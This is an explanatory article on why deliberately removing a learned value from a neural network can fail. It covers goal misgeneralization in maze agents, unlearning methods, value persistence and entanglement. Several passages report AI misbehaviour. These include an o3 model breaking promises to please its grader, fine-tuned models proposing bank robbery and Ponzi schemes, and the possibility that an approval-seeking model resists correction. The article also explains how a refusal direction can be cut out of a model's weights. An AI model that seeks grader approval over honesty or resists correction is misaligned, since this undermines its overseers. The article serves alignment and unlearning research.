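# Why deliberately removing a learned value can fail in neural networks

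## What a learned value is in a network, and what counts as removing it

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples or rewards. Training gives the network abilities, but it can also create a lasting tendency toward some outcome that the developers never intended. Deliberately removing such a tendency is a problem in both machine unlearning, which tries to make trained networks lose particular knowledge or behaviour and keep the rest, and AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. The problem is hard even when everyone agrees on which value to remove.

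A simple video game shows how a network can learn an unwanted value. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to move through mazes that held keys and chests. The agent picked up any key it reached, and opening a chest used up one key. Only opening a chest earned a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce, and an agent that concentrated on finding them would come across enough chests along the way.

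Then the researchers reversed the ratio and tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless. The agent still routinely gathered all of them before it opened the last chest. The extra keys earned it nothing, and the delay lowered its score because later rewards were discounted. Sometimes it went after the pictures of keys in the inventory display in the corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the game trying to reach them while chests stood unopened. Langosco and colleagues described the learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They considered this a plausible reading and allowed that another objective might also fit the behaviour. On any reading, the agent had come to pursue keys as an end, although they were useful only for opening chests.

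In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game with 3 keys and 10 chests in the ordinary mazes and 10 keys and 3 chests in the unusual ones. They mixed some unusual mazes into training, from one in 100,000 up to one in ten. Under standard training, the agent kept over-collecting keys until the share reached about 10%. The wrong goal can persist because it loses little reward when unusual mazes are rare. If α is the share of training mazes that distinguish the two goals, and total reward in a maze ranges from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues keys everywhere has an average loss of at most α. It loses nothing in mazes where both goals call for the same moves, and at most 1 in each of the others. Real training never reaches a perfect score, but ends within some margin ε of it. If α is no greater than ε, an agent with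 the wrong goal can therefore count as fully trained.

This key-collecting is a learned value, meaning a disposition that a system acquires in training and that steers its choices toward some outcome across many situations, including ones it never met in training. The term implies some consistency, which researchers can measure, but not feelings or awareness. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape. They then put each agent into mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs in all, and counted which object it reached first. They gave every object a score and modelled the chance of an agent choosing A over B as σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the favoured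 object in the remaining pairs about 90% of the time, although the reward had never required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects.

### Inside the network

A network's weights are its stored parameters, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output through multiplication and addition. Training repeatedly adjusts them by small amounts to improve the network's score. Afterwards they stay fixed until someone trains or edits the network again. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent related to the keys agent to find cheese in a maze. It has 3.5 million weights, which is tiny by present standards.

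Activations are the temporary signals that the weights produce on a given input, so they change with every frame of the game or every word of a text. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined 32,768 activations about halfway through the cheese agent's network, arranged in 128 grids called channels. Eleven of the channels tracked where the cheese was. Setting a single activation in one of these channels to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, with no change to the weights.

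Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on a smaller set of examples or rewards. Developers of language models use it to turn a network that can continue a text into an assistant that answers questions, and to correct the assistant later. Because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, what the network learned earlier can survive. When Brown and Young trained maze agents on two goals in turn, values from the first stage remained after the second.

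Reward training, or reinforcement learning, uses scores instead of examples. The network acts, a game or a grader returns a number, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring actions more likely next time. The keys agent trained this way for 200 million steps. A reward doesn't indicate *why* an action was good, so an agent that fetches a key to open a chest receives the same reward as one that fetches the key for its own sake.

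The same can happen in large language models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reward-training run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each version on invented documents, so that one copy acquired the belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task and another the belief that it rewarded honesty. They then gave the copies a choice between keeping a promise and completing a task. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time under the first belief and 9% under the second, compared with 40% and 24% for the early version. The grader's approval, originally a stand-in for what the developers intended, had come to steer the model's choices somewhat as keys steered the agent. The parallel is not exact, because the measure does not distinguish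 a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other aim. Højmark and colleagues also argue that such a disposition may be hard to train away, because a model that correctly anticipates its grader scores as well as one that shares its developers' intentions.

Nobody wrote an instruction to collect keys, so there is no line of code to delete. The same is true of language models, whose strategies are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Mini and colleagues found that the goal was spread out and duplicated even in the small cheese agent. Editing all eleven channels instead of one raised their measure of how well they could redirect the agent only from 0.647 to 0.695, where 1 would mean that it always took the direct path to the chosen square. Moving the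 actual cheese worked better than either, so the search must have missed other cheese-seeking machinery in the network. The eleven channels also carried information about more than the cheese's location. When the researchers replaced the channels' activations with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the agent's most likely move at a crucial junction changed in 40% of cases. It still changed in 11% of cases when the activations came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place.

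### Values, capabilities and facts

A capability is what a system can do, as distinct from what it tends to pursue. The keys agent kept its skills in the test mazes, where it navigated and picked things up competently. Langosco and colleagues turned this distinction into a formal test. The test computes the probability of a path τ that the agent has followed under two mixtures: p_agt(τ), which averages over agents that pursue some goal, and p_dev(τ), which averages over simple devices that map what is in front of them to a move. If the reward is low but p_agt is larger on average, the system is pursuing the wrong goal. If p_dev is larger, the system has probably just broken down. In a small grid world, the test gave a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to paths that reliably led to the wrong square, and 0.07 to paths of a policy that got lost. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible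 in much larger environments, so it is useful mainly for making the distinction precise.

Psychologists who design tests have a different way to draw the line, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, carried it over to AI. Their word for a systematic tendency in behaviour is propensity, a wider class that includes values along with biases and matters of style. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) puts the contrast informally as what a system can do against what it tends to do. For a capability of strength θ and a task of difficulty b, the chance of success is

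σ(a(θ − b)),

where a sets how sharply the curve rises. More ability never hurts. For a propensity the chance of success is proportional to a product of two such curves,

σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)),

which is high only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Suppose a system has a liking for red and must pick the pot with more money in it. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, the slightest preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200, the system can like red a good deal and still choose correctly. It can count perfectly well in both cases.

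The keys agent is an example. A very strong pull toward keys does harm in a maze with ten keys and three chests, but not in one with three keys and ten chests. Too weak a pull would do harm in both mazes, because chests do not open without keys. Reducing key-collecting to zero would therefore be a poor way to repair the agent.

A stored fact differs from both a value and a capability because it has definite content, which a question can elicit and which is either right or wrong. A system can store the fact that keys open chests and be able to reach keys without any tendency to hoard them. An edit meant to remove the hoarding should leave the fact and the ability intact.

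### Emergent misalignment as a test case

To study removal, researchers need dispositions they can produce on demand. In language models, they usually use emergent misalignment, which is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with deliberate security holes and the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

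Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with sets of 6,000 questions with wrong answers, in fields such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained only on bad advice about cars proposed robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Reward training with a grader that favoured wrong answers also produced the effect. The researchers found a direction, meaning a line in the space of activations along which some feature varies, that they named the "toxic persona". Pushing the activations one way along it made a normal GPT-4o misbehave, and pushing them the other way suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models.

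Emergent misalignment resembles a learned value in that it reaches situations far from the training examples, but the resemblance is imperfect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect as broad but uneven; in one comparison, harmlessness scores ranged from 73 to 99 depending on the question. Emergent misalignment may be closer to a set of loosely related habits than to a single aim like collecting keys. It is convenient to study because the experimenters still have the network from before the bad fine-tuning and can compare an edited network with it.

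### A standard for removal

For facts, an exact standard exists. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, write θ for the weights of the trained network, U for the unlearning procedure, and Y for the answer to some question, treated as a thing that could have turned out otherwise. The procedure has fully removed the answer if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

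where I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, which is 1948. Imagine a second world in which the year was 1949 and the training texts gave that date. Train a network in each world, apply U to both, and hand one of them to an expert with unlimited skill at reading weights. If the expert can do no better than toss a coin over which world it came from, the fact is gone. The two sets of weights may well differ, since training involves chance, but no difference may depend on the year. A network that has merely stopped giving the date fails this standard, and hiding of that kind is common: Deeb and Roger could recover at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts that several popular methods had supposedly erased.

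The standard applies only to answers that are practically impossible to guess. A network with no record of the WHO's founding could still infer that it did not happen a million years ago, and nobody would count that as a failure of unlearning.

This limit is a problem for keys, because any sufficiently clever agent that earns rewards for opening chests can work out again that keys are useful. Letting Y record whether the network ever acquired the disposition to hoard would make the formula too strict. Two agents with different training histories will also differ in harmless ways, such as how well they cope with crowded mazes, and each of those differences would reveal the history. A narrower comparison is more sensible for a value. Removing a value means editing the network so that, in the relevant respect, it is like one that never acquired the value.

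Such a reference network is easy to get for the keys agent, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues produced agents without the fault by including enough key-rich mazes in training. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, a sound agent takes the keys it needs and opens the chests. In a maze with three keys and ten chests, it still tries to collect every key. If a more capable sound agent were told that each chest now takes two keys, it would collect six keys for three chests, whereas an edited agent that had only learned to stop at three would still stop there. Collecting keys is therefore evidence that removal has failed only when the agent collects more than it can use.

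A reference network is harder to choose for language models. The network from before a bad fine-tuning run may already contain most of what makes up the disposition, even if it never acquired the disposition itself. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading account on which the misaligned personas already exist as directions in that earlier network and fine-tuning only amplifies them. For values that formed gradually over a long training run, there is usually no earlier version that lacks the value and is equally capable.

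Attempts to remove a value fail to meet this standard in three ways. The value may be entangled with useful capabilities, meaning that they share weights or activation patterns, so an edit that stops the agent hoarding keys may also stop it fetching the keys it needs. The edit may only mask the value, keeping it out of the network's outputs in some or all contexts while leaving what produces it in the weights. The network may also relearn a suppressed value during further training, often faster than it did the first time.

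## Choosing an edit: suppress the value, cut it out or train in another

The most direct way to get a network without an unwanted value is to train a new one from scratch and leave out whatever produced the value. That is usually impractical for a large language model, so developers edit the network they have. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, sorts editing methods by what they are designed to do. Some are meant to eliminate what the network learned, and others only to keep it out of the outputs without removing it. However, the survey reviews growing evidence that many methods designed for removal work more like suppression.

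### Pushing against the behaviour

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on its examples. For a language model the loss on a text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to that text. Gradient ascent flips the sign: it raises the loss on examples of the unwanted behaviour, so the network becomes less likely to produce them. On its own this tends to damage everything else the network can do, so developers usually add a second set of examples on which they keep the loss low. The combination is gradient difference, which Deeb and Roger write as

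loss = −forget loss + α × retain loss.

The forget loss covers the behaviour to remove, the retain loss covers the behaviour to keep, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. Setting α to 0 gives plain gradient ascent.

Gradient ascent came to language models from earlier work on classifiers, and it could also be applied to the keys agent. The forget set would hold recordings of the agent fetching a fourth key when only three chests remain. The retain set would show it fetching keys it needs, opening chests and finding its way around. Training would make the moves in the forget set less likely and those in the retain set more likely, and could change any weight in the network.

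Gradient difference is appealing because it needs only examples, not knowledge of where in the network the value is stored. Deeb and Roger tuned several methods so that accuracy on the material to keep fell by no more than 5%. Within that limit, gradient difference still lowered accuracy on the facts to forget, while training on wrong answers had a weaker effect.

Subtracting the forget loss causes trouble because that loss has no upper limit. Cutting p from 0.1 to 0.01 raises −log p by 2.3, and cutting it again to 0.001 raises it by another 2.3, even though the behaviour has almost gone by then. Training can therefore keep lowering the total loss by making ever larger changes to the network. Ren and colleagues describe gradient ascent as highly sensitive to its settings and liable to degrade the network badly. One common safeguard is a different retain loss, which penalises changes from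 the network's original output probabilities on the retain set.

Bu and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, deal with steps that help one aim and hurt the other. Let g_r and g_f be the gradients of the retain loss and the forget loss, meaning the directions in weight space in which each loss rises fastest. Their method moves the weights against

g_r/‖g_r‖ − g_f/‖g_f‖,

where dividing by ‖g‖ scales a gradient to length 1. A small enough step of this kind lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss. It fails only when the two gradients point exactly the same way, because then the difference is zero and the weights stay where they are. For the keys agent that would mean that the quickest way to reduce hoarding was also the quickest way to ruin its fetching of useful keys, which is entanglement in its purest form.

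### Preferences and rewards

Negative preference optimisation keeps the push but makes it fade. It compares the current network with a frozen copy of the original, using the loss

−(2/β) · log σ(−β log(p/p₀)),

averaged over the unwanted examples. Here p and p₀ are the probabilities that the current and original networks give to an example, and β controls how quickly the push fades. At the start p equals p₀ and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. With β = 1, it has dropped to 18% of that strength by the time p is a tenth of p₀. The keys agent would meet firm correction at first and hardly any once it seldom went after useless keys. According to Ren and colleagues, the network provably runs away from its starting point exponentially more slowly than under gradient ascent, and so keeps more of its abilities.

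Reward training would let the agent act and then score what it did. Subtracting points for every key would be crude, because it would discourage collecting useful keys along with useless ones. It makes more sense to leave the reward alone and add mazes with plenty of keys, because hoarding lowers the score there.

A small share of such informative levels can be enough. In CoinRun, another game that Langosco and colleagues studied, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. The agents learned to run right, and they often ran past a coin placed elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels made this much less common. In the keys game, the share needed was about 10%. These agents trained on the mixture from the beginning, though, and an agent that already has the habit may need more.

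Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to automate the choice of mazes. Their programs favoured mazes with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. When a program could calculate the best possible score exactly, its most flexible version largely prevented the wrong goal, even when only one training maze in 100,000 was informative. When a program had to estimate that score from the agent's past results, it did worse in the keys game than ordinary training. Agents rarely earn a high score by chance in mazes with few chests, so the estimates were unreliable in the informative mazes. Developers who already know that their agent hoards keys can skip this search and supply key-rich mazes themselves, if they can trust the reward in those mazes.

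All of these methods judge a network by its outputs alone, so they put no direct pressure on the machinery that feeds those outputs.

### Scrambling the signals behind it

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, acts on activations instead. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives its loss, which in slightly simplified form is

‖M(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖M(x_r) − M₀(x_r)‖²,

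averaged over the examples and over the tokens, or pieces of words, in each one. M(x) stands for the activations at a chosen layer when the network reads x, and M₀(x) for the activations of a frozen copy of the original. The vector u is a random direction of length 1 that stays fixed throughout, and c sets how far along it to aim. Minimising the first term drives the activations on every forget example x_f towards the same meaningless point. Minimising the second keeps the activations on the retain examples x_r where they were. Unlike the forget loss in gradient ascent, the first term can't improve forever, since it reaches its minimum when the activations arrive at the target.

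Developers can measure this loss at one layer and change others. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes how gradients run back from the target layer to whichever layers developers leave trainable, which lets developers make the edit more local or more spread out. In the usual version, only a few lower layers change.

RMU has a good record on facts. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) reports that it can lower a model's score on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biological knowledge, without greatly lowering its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. It takes a lot of computing, because the method has to process both sets of examples. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the target as knowledge or behaviour, so the procedure is not restricted to facts.

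It still seems a poor fit for values. For the keys agent, the forget set would consist of moments when the agent already has enough keys and more are available. Training would turn the activations at those moments into noise. The agent might well stop collecting surplus keys, but it might also stop opening chests, because the later layers would have no usable input. Developers still want competent actions in the situations where an unwanted value shows up, whereas they can accept gibberish from a language model asked about a dangerous virus, because nobody wanted that answer.

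The noise can also spread to later tokens. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes RMU as highly sensitive to keywords and as acting like a switch, with activations staying distorted for every token after a hazardous concept appears in a prompt. Ren and colleagues class RMU as suppression.

### Cutting out a direction

A narrower edit removes a single direction from the activations. Researchers have used it mostly on refusal, the learned tendency of a language model to decline harmful requests. They average the activations on harmful prompts, subtract the average on harmless ones, and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction r̂. Then they replace every activation vector x, as *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sets out, with

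x′ = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx).

The term r̂ᵀx is the distance that x extends along the direction r̂, and the formula subtracts that much. For example, if r̂ points along the first axis of a plane, the point (3, 4) becomes (0, 4).

Developers can run this calculation at every layer each time the network processes an input. They can also build it into the weights once, by changing every matrix W that writes to the signal passing from layer to layer:

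W′ = W − r̂(r̂ᵀW).

After that, the network cannot write anything along r̂. The two versions have the same effect on behaviour, but the second is stored in the weights, so copying them copies the edit too.

The method needs no further training, only enough examples to find the direction, and it doesn't change the activations in any perpendicular direction. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), it also removes all the information about the concept that a simple weighted sum of the activations could recover, but the new activations may not correspond to anything meaningful to the network. For example, if the activations measure 10 along the direction when a model refuses and 6 when it complies, setting that value to 0 matches neither state. One model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produced nonsense after this edit.

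Removing a direction can also leave some of what produces the behaviour in place. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* describes an experiment in which Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction and then added it back, and the model refused again. The later layers could evidently still respond to that direction.

For the keys agent, it would be hard to find a direction that represents pursuing keys rather than seeing them. Comparing mazes that have spare keys with mazes that have none would mix the two, and an agent that cannot detect keys cannot collect the ones it needs to open chests. It would be better to look only at moments when the agent already has enough keys, and compare its activations when it heads for another key with those when it heads for a chest. Even then, one direction might not be enough. In the related cheese agent, Mini and colleagues found that the goal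 was spread over at least eleven channels, which also carried other information.

Task arithmetic, which Ren and colleagues also cover, subtracts a direction from the weights. Developers would train a copy of the keys agent to hoard even more, measure how its weights changed, and subtract that change from the original agent's weights. This assumes that the change reflects little besides hoarding, but practice at hoarding would presumably also make the agent better at fetching keys in general.

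### Training in a replacement

An agent that loses a value still has to decide where to go, so developers could train it towards a new goal and hope that it displaces the old one. Brown and Young tested this directly in maze experiments.

Their goals were objects in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, plus, diamond and ring), which makes 12 coloured shapes. Each maze was an 8-by-8 grid that the agent saw as a picture. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal, which ended the game, and lost 0.1 for every other move. The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 objects for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a different one of the eight red or black objects. This gave them 108 agents to analyse, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the tests they added green and two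 unfamiliar shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Every agent played 100 mazes with each pair.

The two-stage agents kept preferences from their first goal after learning the second. An agent trained to seek blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, alongside its new preference for crosses. Across the two-stage agents, a feature that belonged only to the first goal had a much higher value than in matched agents never trained on it.

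A new goal was harder to instil when it shared a feature with the old one. Agents trained on red diamonds and then on red crosses came to value red more, and they valued crosses much less than agents trained only on red crosses. Their pull towards red already led them to the new goal, so learning about crosses could add little reward. The training records fit this explanation. Performance often dropped for a while when the goal changed, but not for some agents whose old values already covered part of the new goal. When goals shared a feature, reversing the order of the stages could also change an agent's final preferences considerably.

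Brown and Young account for these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with a list w of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change that list. An object's value is v = φ·Sw, where φ marks which features the object has and S is a matrix that makes some features easier to learn than others and lets some affect each other. When the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability σ(v). Training on a goal raises v until it reaches a target of 1/τ and then stops, where τ is a constant that allows for imperfect learning. If the list was w₀ before a stage of training, afterwards it is approximately

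w = w₀ + [(1/τ − φ·Sw₀) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] · Sᵀφ.

The fraction measures how far the goal's value falls short of the target, and Sᵀφ is the direction in which training moves the list.

Geometrically, all the lists that give the goal its target value form a hyperplane, a flat surface in ten-dimensional space. Training projects the current list onto that hyperplane, which means moving it to the nearest point there. A second stage projects the result onto the hyperplane for the new goal. This changes the list only as much as the new goal requires, and no step returns the old values to zero.

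For example, suppose every feature starts at 0, S has no effect and the target is 1. Training on red diamonds raises red and diamond to 0.5 each. A red cross then has a value of 0.5 from its colour alone, which is 0.5 short of the target. Training on red crosses makes up the shortfall by raising red and cross by 0.25 each.

| Stage | Red | Diamond | Cross | Value of a red diamond | Value of a red cross |
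|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After red diamonds | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After red crosses | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

The agent has fully learned its second goal, the red cross, but still prefers the first, the red diamond. Given a choice between the two, it picks the red diamond with probability σ(0.25), or about 56%. Red has grown stronger, but cross has reached only 0.25, half of what it would have reached in an agent trained only on red crosses. If the first goal had been a blue diamond, which shares no features with a red cross, all four features would have ended at 0.5 and the agent would have been equally likely to choose either goal.

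The real agents behaved much as the model predicts. Brown and Young fitted a single set of 57 constants to 298 agents, including some from mazes with a second, worthless object. The fitted model identified the favoured object in about 88% of the pairs where an agent had a clear preference. Its prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.204 for a version that used only the last stage and 0.368 for uniform guessing. A version that ignored the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, so order explains only a little of the variation. These results come from one type of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each history. The model also assumes that the values of colour and shape add up, which may not hold for more complicated goals.

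Worthless objects can help lower an old value. In the model, such an object lowers the value of its own features in proportion to how often the agent would choose it. Suppose that, after the last row of the table, the red-cross mazes also contain a red diamond that earns nothing. The next training step changes cross, red and diamond in the proportions +0.62, +0.14 and −0.48. The preference for diamonds starts to fall because following it reduces reward. Extra keys in a maze with few chests would do the same for the keys agent.

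### Values that fade unasked

Developers can also lose a value without trying to. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 language model that had been mid-trained (trained between general pretraining and final fine-tuning) on 3,000 synthetic texts to instil compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned one copy on 5,000 examples of general helpfulness and another on 5,000 examples of coding, and used a separate language model to score the answers to 30 English test questions.

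The original scored 60.2% for compassion. The helpfulness copy fell to 35.7%, while the coding copy scored 65.2%, which was not significantly different from the original. In one question, a farmer whose land was overrun by wild horses asked for help with options such as culling them. The helpfulness copy recommended culling and fencing and quoted a price per head. The coding copy also put culling first, but discussed the difficulty of killing them humanely and mentioned fertility control and adoption. The helpfulness copy also scored lower than the original in other languages (22.9% against 38.6%), although all the fine-tuning examples were in English.

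Seawell and colleagues attribute the difference to overlap. Giving advice and opinions may draw on the same parts of the network as compassion does, while writing code mostly draws on others. They did not look inside the network to check. The difference may instead come from poor-quality helpfulness examples, which were taken from a dataset called Dolly. The helpfulness copy's score on the test's control questions fell from 56% to 22%, which may indicate general damage as well as a loss of compassion.

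A second experiment used reward training and a different helpfulness dataset. Helpfulness training again did more harm, with a score of 15.4% compared with 30.3% after coding. This is evidence that Dolly's quality isn't the whole explanation, but the two runs used different graders, which could account for some of the gap. Compassion also fell well below its starting level after reward training on code, so coding preserved the value only in the supervised version. Neither experiment included a third subject, such as mathematics, so it is unclear whether coding does unusually little harm or helpfulness training does an unusual amount.

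Seawell and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning may have suppressed compassion without destroying it in any of the copies. If so, developers could mistake accidental suppression for removal.

### Values that hold

Reward training can also make dispositions harder to shift. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote conversations around 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health and law. At OpenAI, they trained a model with rewards for those traits on 5% of its data and ordinary reward training on the rest. They then fine-tuned both this model and a model from before the reward training to give bad medical advice.

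Both models became worse at medicine. The earlier model also deteriorated far beyond medicine, as expected from emergent misalignment. Its scores on three broader alignment tests, each on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27, while the trait-trained model's fell by only 0.08, 0.07 and 0.16. The protection was much smaller on two medical tests, where the harmful examples applied directly. The trait-trained model lost 0.31 and 0.21 on these, compared with 0.35 and 0.30 for the earlier model.

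Jagadeesh and colleagues note that this comparison cannot separate the effect of the traits from that of extensive reward training in general. Another experiment separates the two for prompts, though not for fine-tuning, by using a comparison model that had received the same amount of reward training without the traits. When a prompt told both models to act as a bad medical adviser, the comparison model's average score on health and mental-health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell only from 0.455 to 0.336. The reward mattered more than the conversations, since a model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests.

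The timing of training may also matter. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) studied models of 135 million and 1 billion weights that were given some of their later training material at an earlier stage. Further fine-tuning erased less of what these models had learned, even where the early exposure had made little or no visible difference to their performance beforehand. Two models can therefore score the same on a behaviour but differ a good deal in how well it survives further training.

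The maze agents kept their old values and the compassionate model appeared to lose its compassion, but the two results are compatible. In the mazes without distractors, a liking for diamonds never lowered the agent's reward, so training did not discourage it. Helpfulness training covered the situations in which the model would have shown compassion, and rewarded or demonstrated answers that left it out. Together, the studies suggest that a value is easiest to displace when the new training covers the situations where the value affects behaviour and favours a different action there. It is harder to displace when it helps to earn the new reward, when it seldom comes up in the new training, or when earlier training reinforced it widely. This is a hypothesis drawn from very different systems, and no experiment has yet varied all of these conditions in a single system.

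If this is right, more practice at opening chests would not stop the keys agent from seeking keys as long as chests outnumber keys, because key-seeking would still earn reward. It might grow stronger, as the preference for red did in the agents that moved from red diamonds to red crosses. The second stage would need mazes with many surplus keys. The trait experiment also gives no reason to think that only good dispositions become entrenched. A model that has learned to seek its grader's approval through long and varied reward training might resist correction just as the trait-trained model resisted harmful fine-tuning.

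## Testing what else the edit damages

Testing the keys agent in mazes with ten keys and three chests would show whether an edit has stopped it from hoarding. Only mazes where keys are scarce and the agent has to fetch every one would show whether the edit also damaged its ability to fetch useful keys. The likely damage depends on how much of the network serves both the value and useful skills, and the evidence on that is mixed.

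### Why a value and a skill overlap

The rewards that strengthened the keys agent's pull towards keys also strengthened its ability to recognise keys and navigate to them. Nothing in training favoured a second key detector for the bad habit, so the agent probably uses the same detector for useful and useless keys, and only its response to them needs to change.

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) gives three further reasons why language models share machinery, in this case for knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses. Harmless and dangerous texts in a field use the same technical vocabulary, so a model trained to predict the next word represents them in similar ways. Their activations are much the same in the early and middle layers and separate mainly in the deeper ones. Networks also store more features than they have dimensions,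 which is called superposition, so one neuron can take part in several unrelated features and a careless change to the weights disturbs other features. Much of this should apply to values too. Flattery and tact, for example, both require a model to work out what the user hopes to hear.

Some overlap between concepts comes from the world itself. Toxic text usually has a negative tone, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that some entanglement between toxicity and sentiment may be inherent. Other overlaps are accidents of the training data. In some systems that represent words as lists of numbers, starting from "doctor", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" leads to roughly "nurse", so changing the gender also changes the job. Similarly, pushing a language model's activations towards positive sentiment can unexpectedly make it refuse fewer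 harmful requests.

### How much of a skill a projection removes

Let s be the part of the activations that carries some skill, such as the signal for where the nearest key is, and let θ be the angle between s and a direction r̂ that developers cut out. The edit subtracts a piece of s with length ‖s‖·|cos θ|. What remains, s′, is perpendicular to that piece, so by Pythagoras

‖s′‖² = ‖s‖²(1 − cos²θ).

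The squared length of a signal is its energy, and the edit removes a fraction cos²θ of it. The skill's signal loses 75% of its energy at an angle of 30°, 25% at 60°, only 3% at 80°, and none at 90°.

The energy a skill loses is only a rough guide to how much its performance will drop. The skill may survive losing most of its energy if later layers use only the sign of a signal, but a loss of 3% could be serious if they rely on a fine distinction that happens to lie along r̂.

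These losses would be tiny if the directions were random. Language models with about 7 billion weights commonly have a width of 4,096 dimensions. The squared components of a direction of length 1 in that space add up to 1, so on average each is 1/4,096. That is also the expected value of cos²θ, where θ is the angle between two random directions, and it corresponds to an angle of about 89°. Removing one random direction would therefore remove about 0.02% of a skill's energy. Removing k random directions would remove k/4,096 of it, so removing a tenth would take about 410 directions.

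Superposition does not change this average overlap. A million random directions in the same space would still overlap by an average of 1/4,096 per pair, although removing one would slightly disturb all the others. A large overlap between a value and a skill must have another cause, such as a shared detector or a history of being useful together.

Small overlaps can still matter when developers push a network along a direction instead of projecting one out. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) compares a direction that separates refusal from compliance with one that separates correct from incorrect reasoning. The cosine between them was small but consistently negative, so changes that improved reasoning tended to move the model away from refusing. Suppose the cosine were −0.05. Projecting out one direction would remove only the square of that, 0.25%,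 from the other's squared length. But moving the model 10 units along the reasoning direction would also move it 0.5 units against the refusal direction, and longer training can make that shift larger.

Developers can measure overlap before they edit, and it seems to help predict the damage. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) examines features related to safety and features that determine which language a model answers in. At a layer of a Llama model where the two sets overlapped little (cosine 0.093), strengthening the features for harmless content cut harmful responses by 12 percentage points and barely affected the output language. Across the study's experiments, a higher cosine predicted more damage to language and fluency, whatever the type of edit. Using only safety features perpendicular to language identity protected the model's Vietnamese but made the safety improvement smaller,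 so an edit that avoids the overlap can leave part of its target in place.

### When harm and skill fall together

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence for deep entanglement. Several proposed defences assume that safety training changes a model's weights along a few special directions. If so, developers could protect those directions, or filter harmful changes out of them, and leave the rest of the model alone. The researchers tested this assumption on five open models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with about 1 to 7 billion weights.

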